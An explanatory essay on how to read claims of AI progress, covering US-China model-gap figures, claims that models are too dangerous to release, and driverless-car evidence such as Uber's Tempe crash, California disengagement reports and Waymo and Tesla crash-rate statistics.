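In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that American and Chinese models were near parity, with a gap of 2.7 percent. Its source, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), concluded that the gap had almost closed. In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, again the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

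A few percent and several months can describe the same gap, but a reader who sees both figures could easily think that the gap closed and then suddenly reopened. Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index was 3.2 percent below Fable 5's, which is more than four months of progress at the usual pace. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI chose to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 8.2 percent.

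The gap between two models' scores also shrinks when a test is too easy. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95 percent on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and were less than two points apart on each, but they were 36 points apart on PortBench. An average over many easy tests will make models look nearly equal, however far apart they are on hard ones.

Some headlines also apply a narrow result to AI in general. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported UK AISI's study. The article limited the finding to cybersecurity, but the headline did not. UK AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

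Other headlines suggest that caution is shrinking the lead. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) paired that debate with China closing the technology gap. Its summary describes both countries as concerned about the risks, so the debate can't easily explain why one would gain on the other. To show that caution reduced the US lead, a reporter would need evidence that it slowed training, because delayed releases and refusals can make the lead look smaller without changing it.

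A reader can correct for much of this by checking which models a report compares, whether they were on general sale, and whether the gap is given in percent or months. Launches need particular care, because a company that releases a model in June may have finished it in March. In that case, the June news is about wider access to a capability the company already had.

### "Too dangerous to release"

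Critics have long suspected that developers withhold models for publicity, and Marcus's remarks about Anthropic's valuation are a recent example. The charge can mean that the model is weaker than the company implies, that it is less dangerous, or that the company is withholding it for some reason other than danger, and different evidence is relevant to each claim.

The critics were mostly wrong about Mythos Preview's strength. UK AISI tested it independently and found an improvement over earlier frontier models, including the ability to carry out multi-stage attacks on weakly defended networks. The improvement was mainly in long attacks. Its score of more than 85 percent on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks was close to those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

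The lead was also short. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of UK AISI's attack simulations. By July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated attack on a company network. Logan Graham of Anthropic had predicted that within a year Mythos would probably "look quite dumb" beside newer models, according to The Decoder.

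It is harder to judge whether Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later, and it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles but was much worse at building attacks on browser software. If GPT-5.5 has caused little harm, that is some evidence that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview earlier. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so we can't tell from its record what would have happened without them. GPT-2's record is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, but that could be because the danger was exaggerated or because the staged release worked.

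The best evidence of a company's motive for delaying or restricting a release would be records from before the announcement, especially if they show what the company required for release and whether it kept to those conditions when a rival launched a product. Test scores can't establish motive, but it would help to know whether the company had enough computers to serve the model, because a shortage could make a restriction convenient regardless of how dangerous the model was.

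If a company also holds models back without announcing them, publicity is less likely to be its motive. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is some evidence of this kind, since the company gave up an early launch and got little attention for it. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives in 2026, when it had far more customers and investors to impress.

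## Driverless cars: supervision, interventions and demonstrations

A car that steers, brakes and crosses junctions by itself may still need a person to watch it. With driver assistance, a human driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) does the entire driving task, including noticing hazards and reacting to them, at least in some conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) uses the term for levels 3 to 5 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale. Waymo's taxis are at level 4, which means they need no human driver within set limits. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla sells to car owners, is driver assistance despite its name.

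Engineers call those limits the operational design domain. They can include the area, road types, top speed and weather. A service that performs perfectly within its limits can be useless just outside them.

A safety monitor sits in the car, or follows it, and can stop it or take over within a second or two. A remote assistant advises a stuck car, for example on whether it may pass a parked lorry, but the car continues to drive itself. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance. Remote assistants can get a stuck car moving but usually can't prevent a sudden collision, so a company that removes its monitors relies on the car to avoid crashes.

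### How a monitor hides failures

Suppose car A makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 2,000 miles, and its monitor catches 99 percent of these mistakes. A then crashes about once in 200,000 miles. Car B has no monitor and makes such a mistake once in 200,000 miles. The two have the same crash record, although B is 100 times more reliable:

crashes per mile = mistakes per mile × (1 − share the monitor catches)

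Passengers can't tell the cars apart either. Someone who takes 20 five-mile rides in car A has a 95 percent chance of seeing no such mistake.

Monitors also catch a smaller share of mistakes as the car improves, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. If A improves to one mistake in 10,000 miles, but its monitor relaxes and catches only 90 percent of mistakes, the car will crash once in 100,000 miles. That is twice as often as before, even though it makes a fifth as many mistakes.

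### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Its sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

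| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", and the system predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still out of its path |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
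| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The monitor turns the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it couldn't predict her path.

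Uber had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the system could check the hazard and the monitor could take over. If a crash was still coming, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash completely, and not just to make the impact less severe.

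In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB didn't attribute those rear-end collisions to sudden braking, but they show why it was reasonable to worry that a car stopping for no reason could be dangerous.

Without suppression, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg. To avoid the crash, the system needed to recognise her sooner. On a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at over 30 mph instead of 39, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

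Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Accounts of the crash often treat the two decisions about braking as one. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". In the final report, NTSB attributed only the one-second delay to false alarms. Volvo and Uber explained that Volvo's braking was disabled because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

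The last safeguard was the monitor, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including nearly all of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Uber had cameras facing its monitors but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

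The one-second delay is the clearest documented case of a developer weakening a safeguard because it also produced false alarms. The delay made the car less able to respond to hazards and did not improve its ability to recognise them, but a passenger would have noticed fewer jolts and might have concluded that the car drove better.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had removed the delay, restored Volvo's braking and put a second person back in each car. It also limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, down from 45 mph on several routes. The cars looked less capable than before when judged by speed and area, although their software was better. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but that doesn't show the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

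### Was Uber preparing a demonstration?

Business Insider investigated this in 2018 by interviewing seven current and former employees and reading internal emails. Uber's self-driving unit was planning a ride for the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and the unit's leaders feared he might close it. In November 2017 a product manager circulated a goal of at most one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

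The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave a safety reason in their email. They argued that emergency manoeuvres were risky if the monitor didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. Some employees thought their leaders wanted to make the car seem further along than it was, while another blamed teams that didn't know what the others were doing. Uber's leaders later played down the Business Insider account. There is good evidence of pressure for a smooth ride, but it doesn't settle whether that pressure caused the change.

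Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* on 4brad that people on a demonstration ride will forgive one strange stop but not three. This gives developers an incentive to remove strange stops. Engineers can do this slowly, by making the car recognise objects better, or quickly, by making it react to fewer of them. A passenger on a short ride along a quiet road would see either change as progress.

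### California's disengagement reports

According to Business Insider, Uber also admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Like its competitors, it had counted the miles a car drove without human help, which can discourage monitors from taking control when they should.

California made a similar measure public. For about a decade, companies testing self-driving cars there had to report their disengagements, the times when a person took control or the system handed it over. Journalists and campaigners ranked the companies by test miles per disengagement.

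Suppose two companies, A and B, test identical cars. A's monitors take over only when a collision seems imminent, which happens twice in 10,000 miles. B's monitors take over whenever they are unsure, which happens 20 times over the same distance. A reports 5,000 miles per disengagement and B reports 500, so A looks ten times better, though the only difference is that its monitors wait longer.

Companies also chose their own routes and decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Driving in a quiet suburb leads to fewer disengagements than driving in a city centre, so a company can improve its average by repeating easy routes.

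Even without these problems, there were sometimes too few disengagements to rank companies reliably. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gave figures from the 2020 reports of 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for its rival Cruise. Waymo had 21 disengagements that year and Cruise had 27, so two more for Waymo would have put Cruise first.

People kept using the measure anyway. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that miles per disengagement at Nuro, another developer, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treated this as a bad sign for a planned taxi service. Nuro's system might have got worse, but harder routes, a new type of car or more careful monitors could produce the same drop.

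The reports also left out the most advanced driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't require them for commercial services, so Waymo's taxi rides without a monitor weren't included. Tesla was missing because it had documented no autonomous testing in California since 2019, and just 562 miles since 2016, according to CBT News.

A better method is to replay each takeover in a simulator and count only those where the car would have hit something. Waymo did this in a 2020 paper on its cars in Arizona and added 29 simulated collisions and minor contacts to the 18 that really happened. With this method, a monitor's caution counts much less against the car, but outsiders have to trust the company's simulator.

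### The present rule

California dropped disengagement reports in regulations approved on 28 April 2026. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old reports included precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company that tests with a monitor on board must now report a takeover only when a malfunction keeps the system from doing its part of the driving reliably.

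California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other new measures, including hard braking and immobilisations, where a driverless car gets stuck. Companies must also report collisions and miles driven. The department is phasing in some provisions. Before a company can apply to run a commercial service, it must test a car for 50,000 miles with a monitor and then for another 50,000 miles without one.

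The new rule is fairer to cautious monitors, but companies still have some discretion in deciding whether a malfunction caused a takeover. Counts of hard braking could also recreate Uber's problem, because a car that suppresses emergency braking will have fewer hard-braking events and look smoother, even if it is more likely to hit someone. Regulators and journalists should read those counts alongside the collision reports.

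### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo runs its public service without monitors. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. State data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras.

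Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat. On 22 January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that rides without a monitor had begun. At first only a few cars ran without monitors, while most of the fleet still had them. Videos from the first days seemed to show other Teslas following the cars without monitors, which would mean that Tesla had moved some of its supervision to another car. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

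| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | About 4,000 vehicles (October) | 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas register (late November) |
| Miles without a monitor | About 220 million (by August) | Over 1 million (early September) |
| Monitor in the car | None in public service | Apparently none in Austin since August |
| Main sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |

The Waymo mileage comes from the company's safety report, quoted in DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026). The Tesla mileage comes from a company event that James (2026) covered in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Tesla's total had been 380,000 miles in late July, so it was growing quickly from a small base, by roughly 15,000 miles a day.

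The fleet figures aren't directly comparable. The register counts Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxis without a steering wheel, whether or not they carry passengers, and leaves out Tesla's other taxis. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of them. Some of the rest may be in storage, and some may be in service but unrecorded.

Comparisons of service area can mislead even more. In autumn 2025, Tesla's service covered about 243 square miles in Austin and Waymo's about 90, but every Tesla taxi there had a human monitor. A company can enlarge its area much more easily when someone in the car can deal with a street it handles badly. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had more than 300 cars and covered about 150 square miles in Austin by September 2026.

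Both companies also use remote help. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff could also drive a car directly, at low speed and as a last resort. Staff numbers don't show how often the cars need help, which would be more useful for comparing capability. Cruise gave such a figure in 2023, saying remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time.

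### What removing the monitor shows

A developer removes its monitors when it believes the car's rate of dangerous mistakes has fallen below what it will accept. The date of removal therefore depends on the car, the developer's risk tolerance and how well the developer has estimated the rate.

Suppose two companies have equally good cars, and both halve their rate of dangerous mistakes every six months. One will accept a mistake every million miles, and the other will accept one every 250,000 miles. The second company accepts four times the risk, so it needs two fewer halvings and removes its monitors a year earlier. Anyone who ranks the companies by that date will wrongly conclude that its cars are a year ahead.

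A company can run a few cars without monitors long before it would dare to run thousands, because a larger fleet makes more mistakes at the same error rate. With ten driverless cars that each drive 100 miles a day, a company would cover 365,000 miles in a year and might expect one or two serious mistakes at the bolder company's rate. With 4,000 such cars, it would expect about 600. Musk's announcement in January was therefore much weaker evidence of capability than the removal of monitors across Austin in August.

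The decision to run a car without anyone in it to take over shows that the company was willing to take the risk and that the car can finish ordinary trips that way, but only the miles that follow can show how well it drives. Waymo is far ahead on that evidence, with about 220 times Tesla's distance, and its crash record over those miles is more informative about its cars than any launch date.

On Tesla's July earnings call, according to DSHR's Blog, Musk explained the company's slow expansion by calling safety the constraint and saying that Tesla was trying not to harm anyone. This may be sincere, but it doesn't show that Tesla's cars are more capable than the slow expansion suggests. If Tesla kept monitors because its cars still needed them, the slow expansion reflects a lack of capability. Publishing how often monitors had to step in, with replays of each case, would help to show whether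 the cars still needed them.

Regulation doesn't explain all of the gap between Waymo and Tesla either. EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in California and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. Tesla logged no miles there for six years while Musk promised driverless taxis within months. California now requires 50,000 miles for each stage of testing, which Tesla would cover in about four days at its pace in Texas last summer. Tesla's absence from California's test data is mostly its own choice and weak evidence about how well its cars drive.

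### Test rides and the 2016 video

Reporters often compare Tesla's and Waymo's services by riding in both. SlashGear's *Tesla Vs Waymo* collects several such tests from Tesla's supervised period. MotorTrend's Tesla turned right across a wide sidewalk without stopping. The San Francisco Standard found that Waymo picked people up further away because its cars are designed to avoid building entrances. A passenger might well blame Waymo's technology for the extra walk, though it partly reflects a precaution. Waymo's cars completed the trips faster in these tests despite their caution.

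These rides are useful for judging comfort, waiting times and obvious errors. They can't show how often a car makes a dangerous mistake, because most reporters would see no mistakes in an afternoon of riding, even in car A from the earlier example.

A company's own video can be even less representative. In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car driving through streets and onto a highway before parking itself. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". Musk promoted it as a drive with no human input at all.

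In January 2023, Reuters reported testimony about the film from Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's head of Autopilot software. The car had followed a predetermined route using a three-dimensional map, which Tesla's customers didn't have. Drivers had taken control during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy testified that the film was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy.

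Tesla's disengagement report indicates how selective the film was. Around the time of filming, Tesla's test cars drove 550 miles in California with 182 disengagements, about one every three miles. At that rate, a car would complete ten miles without help in roughly one attempt in 28. Practising a single mapped route would improve the odds but make the film even less informative about other roads.

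The report was public within months, but the film had already spread widely. A viewer could reasonably have concluded that only the law was preventing Tesla from operating a driverless car. Tesla's first driverless taxi rides without a monitor came more than nine years later.

In July 2026, Elluswamy also announced the 380,000 unsupervised miles, with "zero notable incidents". DSHR's Blog quotes a Bloomberg columnist's objection that Tesla decides what counts as notable. The mileage claim is still much better evidence than the film because it covers ordinary service and gives a distance, but an outsider needs the full list of incidents to check it.

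Waymo's announcements need careful reading too. When it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 cities. A count of cities also gives each the same weight, although some of the services had only a few dozen cars and San Francisco had more than 1,200.

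### Tesla's case

Tesla's supporters argue that Waymo is ahead today but Tesla may have the more general technology. This is a serious argument, and these figures don't measure that generality. Waymo drives in areas it has prepared, with expensive sensors and detailed maps. Tesla's system for car owners works on most American roads with cameras alone, so it has had to handle a far wider range of places. If Tesla can make that system reliable enough to drive alone, it could spread quickly and cheaply, while Waymo has to prepare each new city.

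The engineer Henry Liu, quoted in DSHR's Blog, observed that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Good results in safety comparisons based on that driving don't guarantee good results on fast rural roads or in snow.

But Tesla shows its system's breadth mainly with a human driver in the seat, who corrects its mistakes. A system that handles 99 percent of situations everywhere is impressive as driver assistance, but it isn't reliable enough to run a taxi without a driver. Tesla's taxis without monitors have also stayed within mapped boundaries, so they haven't yet shown that the technology works everywhere.

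Waymo's expansion also weakens the claim that its approach can't spread. In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that cameras alone may be enough to roughly match human drivers, but that safety stops improving too early without other sensors. Lidar helps the car see pedestrians in the dark or in a dust storm. It is therefore part of the car's ability to drive, and a fair comparison can't exclude it as an optional precaution, although a buyer may care about its cost.

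An evaluator could test how well each system generalises by taking both to towns that neither company has prepared for. The cars would drive the same routes with monitors who follow the same rules, and independent engineers would replay every takeover to see whether it had been necessary. If Tesla's cars needed fewer takeovers, that would be good evidence for its claim to a more general system, even while Waymo operated the better taxi service.

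## Driverless cars: comparing crash rates

The simplest way to compare two driverless fleets is to divide each one's crashes by the miles it has driven. A fleet with 6 crashes in 2 million miles has a rate of 3 per million, while one with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower rate, 2 per million, despite having more crashes. The second fleet may still drive less safely if it keeps to quieter roads or reports fewer of its minor crashes.

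Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to remove such differences from a comparison of Waymo with human drivers. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. The figures in this table come from their paper and from Waymo's own published comparison.

| What differs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Road type | Freeways have few crashes per mile, so a fleet that uses them looks safer than an equally good one on city streets |
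| City | Human drivers had 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.6 in Phoenix, where the law requires reports of cheaper damage |
| Time of day | Crash rates are generally higher late at night |
| Speed | The same mistake does more harm at 45 mph than at 20 |
| Severity | In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph |
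| Reporting threshold | Companies report scrapes that most drivers never mention to the police |
| Fault | A car that someone hits from behind at a red light has a crash on its record |
| Monitor | A person in the car can prevent crashes it would have had alone |

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company reports every crash involving one of its cars, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look more than 1.7 times as high as it should.

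### Supervised miles

The crash rate of a supervised fleet measures the car and its human supervisor together, so it can't show how often the car alone would crash. If the supervisor took the wheel just before an impact, the crash could be counted as one that happened under human control. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted a crash against the automation if the supervisor took over only to try to avoid it.

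Tesla's figures for its customers' cars have the same problem. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than with human drivers. But owners using the system are also watching the road, and they can choose to switch it on only where it works well.

The mix of roads also changes over time. Within a year, city driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of the miles in Tesla's reports. If the system crashed three times per million miles in cities and once on highways, that shift alone would raise its overall rate by 7 percent, from 1.72 to 1.84. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, alleging "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

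### How many miles are enough

A fleet that has driven n miles without a crash doesn't have a crash rate of zero. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

After a million miles without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as three per million.

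Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years.

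Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported Tesla's summer claim that its cars without monitors had driven that distance with no notable incidents. Even if the claim is accurate, the bound allows a rate of almost eight notable incidents per million miles. By Waymo's estimate of human crash rates in Austin, an average driver would have a 94 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without a serious-injury crash, and about a 41 percent chance of doing so without a crash that sets off any airbag.

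When a fleet has had a few crashes, its crash rate also has a lower limit. For three crashes in one million miles, the lower limit is 0.6 per million, the rate at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper limit is 8.8 per million, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so this fleet's rate could be anywhere from about a sixth of the human rate to about twice that rate. With ten crashes in a million miles, the interval would be 4.8 to 18.4 per million, and the fleet would almost certainly be worse than human drivers.

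Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's record doesn't settle the question. DSHR's Blog quotes the researcher Matthew Raifman, who noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death.

But Raifman's comparison mixes units. Each vehicle in a fatal crash counts as involved, so involvements are more common than the figure of 80 million suggests. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected from Waymo's cities, human drivers were in a fatal crash once per 45 million miles, which makes Waymo look safer than human drivers. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because two events are consistent with any true rate between one per 18 million miles and one per 525 million. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University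 estimated that a clear answer would take about 2 billion miles.

### Waymo's safety studies

Injuries are common enough to study now. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study.

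Waymo has since applied the same general approach to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It takes the human benchmark from police reports and official mileage in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes.

The table shows how many crashes Waymo's cars had and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals are based on Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact. The benchmark comes from billions of miles of driving, so its chance variation is small.

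| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
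| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

The advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, where the other driver is often the one who fails to stop. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

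Waymo's researchers produced both the journal study and the update, and the company chose the benchmark. But outsiders can repeat the calculation, because Waymo uses crash reports from a public federal database and offers its data for download. Henry Liu, the engineer who objected to comparisons based on slow urban streets, also told the journalist David Zipper that Waymo controls which information it shares, and asked for controlled experiments.

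The IIHS study is the best independent check so far, though it is still a preprint. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its three researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60 to 75 percent).

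The two sources disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo gives more weight to dense districts with high crash rates, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 76 percent instead of 90 percent. Waymo is right to adjust for location, but the size of its lead over human drivers depends heavily on how it does so.

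Both studies still compare driving under somewhat different conditions. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Neither study could match driving by time of day, because the official mileage figures don't include it. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, which had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did.

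Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. About 81 percent of those crashes only damaged property, compared with 55 percent when someone was on board. Empty seats therefore explain part of the drop in injuries, but probably not most of it. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 percent, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

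### Tesla's federal crash reports

Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. For nearly a year, Tesla marked its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could count the crashes but couldn't assess what had happened in them. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists the descriptions Tesla later released. The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

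The 17 crashes fall into four groups:

- In eight, another road user hit the Tesla, usually while it was stopped. A pedicab clipped its mirror, for example, and a bus scraped past it.
- In five, the system hit something fixed or parked, namely a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a tow truck.
- In two, a remote driver had taken over a stopped car and drove it into a fence or a barricade.
- In the other two, a dog ran into the car and a punctured tyre touched a kerb.

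This record looks very different if it leaves out crashes that other drivers caused. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, described a period in the summer with two crashes, both caused by people who drove into a stationary Tesla. Excluding such crashes can make a car that stops abruptly or hesitates look safer than it is, because the driver behind usually gets the blame. It is better to compare all crashes first and then report fault separately.

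The crashes with a remote driver are hard to attribute to either the car or the person. Motorhead found five by the autumn, and Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged in each. The driving errors were human, but in at least four cases a person was driving because the car had stopped or couldn't go on. Leaving these crashes out would hide situations that the car couldn't handle.

### Do Tesla's robotaxis crash several times as often as people?

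Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* based this claim on nine crashes. Fortune (2026) later counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. It compared this with two rates for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla) and one crash per 500,000 miles (NHTSA), and concluded that the robotaxis crashed four to eight times as often.

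Tesla's mileage was an estimate, projected from about 700,000 paid miles through November. If paid miles leave out empty driving, the fleet drove more miles than estimated and its crash rate was lower. Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, according to a Hunter College report quoted on DSHR's Blog. At that ratio, Tesla's cars would have driven almost 1.4 million miles and crashed two to five times as often as human drivers.

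NHTSA's figure also seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Americans drive about 540,000 miles per police-reported crash but only about 300,000 per crashed vehicle. Using the second number lowers Fortune's upper estimate from eight times to about five, even if the mileage stays the same.

The comparison depends most on which crashes are counted. An ordinary driver wouldn't call the police about a clipped mirror, so most human statistics leave out such crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in Austin had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, which is equivalent to 2.8 over 800,000 miles. If 22 percent of Tesla's 14 crashes over that distance were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla had about three. The interval for Tesla's rate would then be 0.8 to 11 crashes per million miles, which includes rates far lower and far higher than the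 human rate.

The 22 percent may be too low for Tesla, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage in June 2025, just before the robotaxi service opened. But we could rule out chance with the usual confidence only if at least seven of the 14 crashes were reportable. Most descriptions are of minor contact at under 10 mph, so the claim that the cars crashed several times as often as people isn't well supported.

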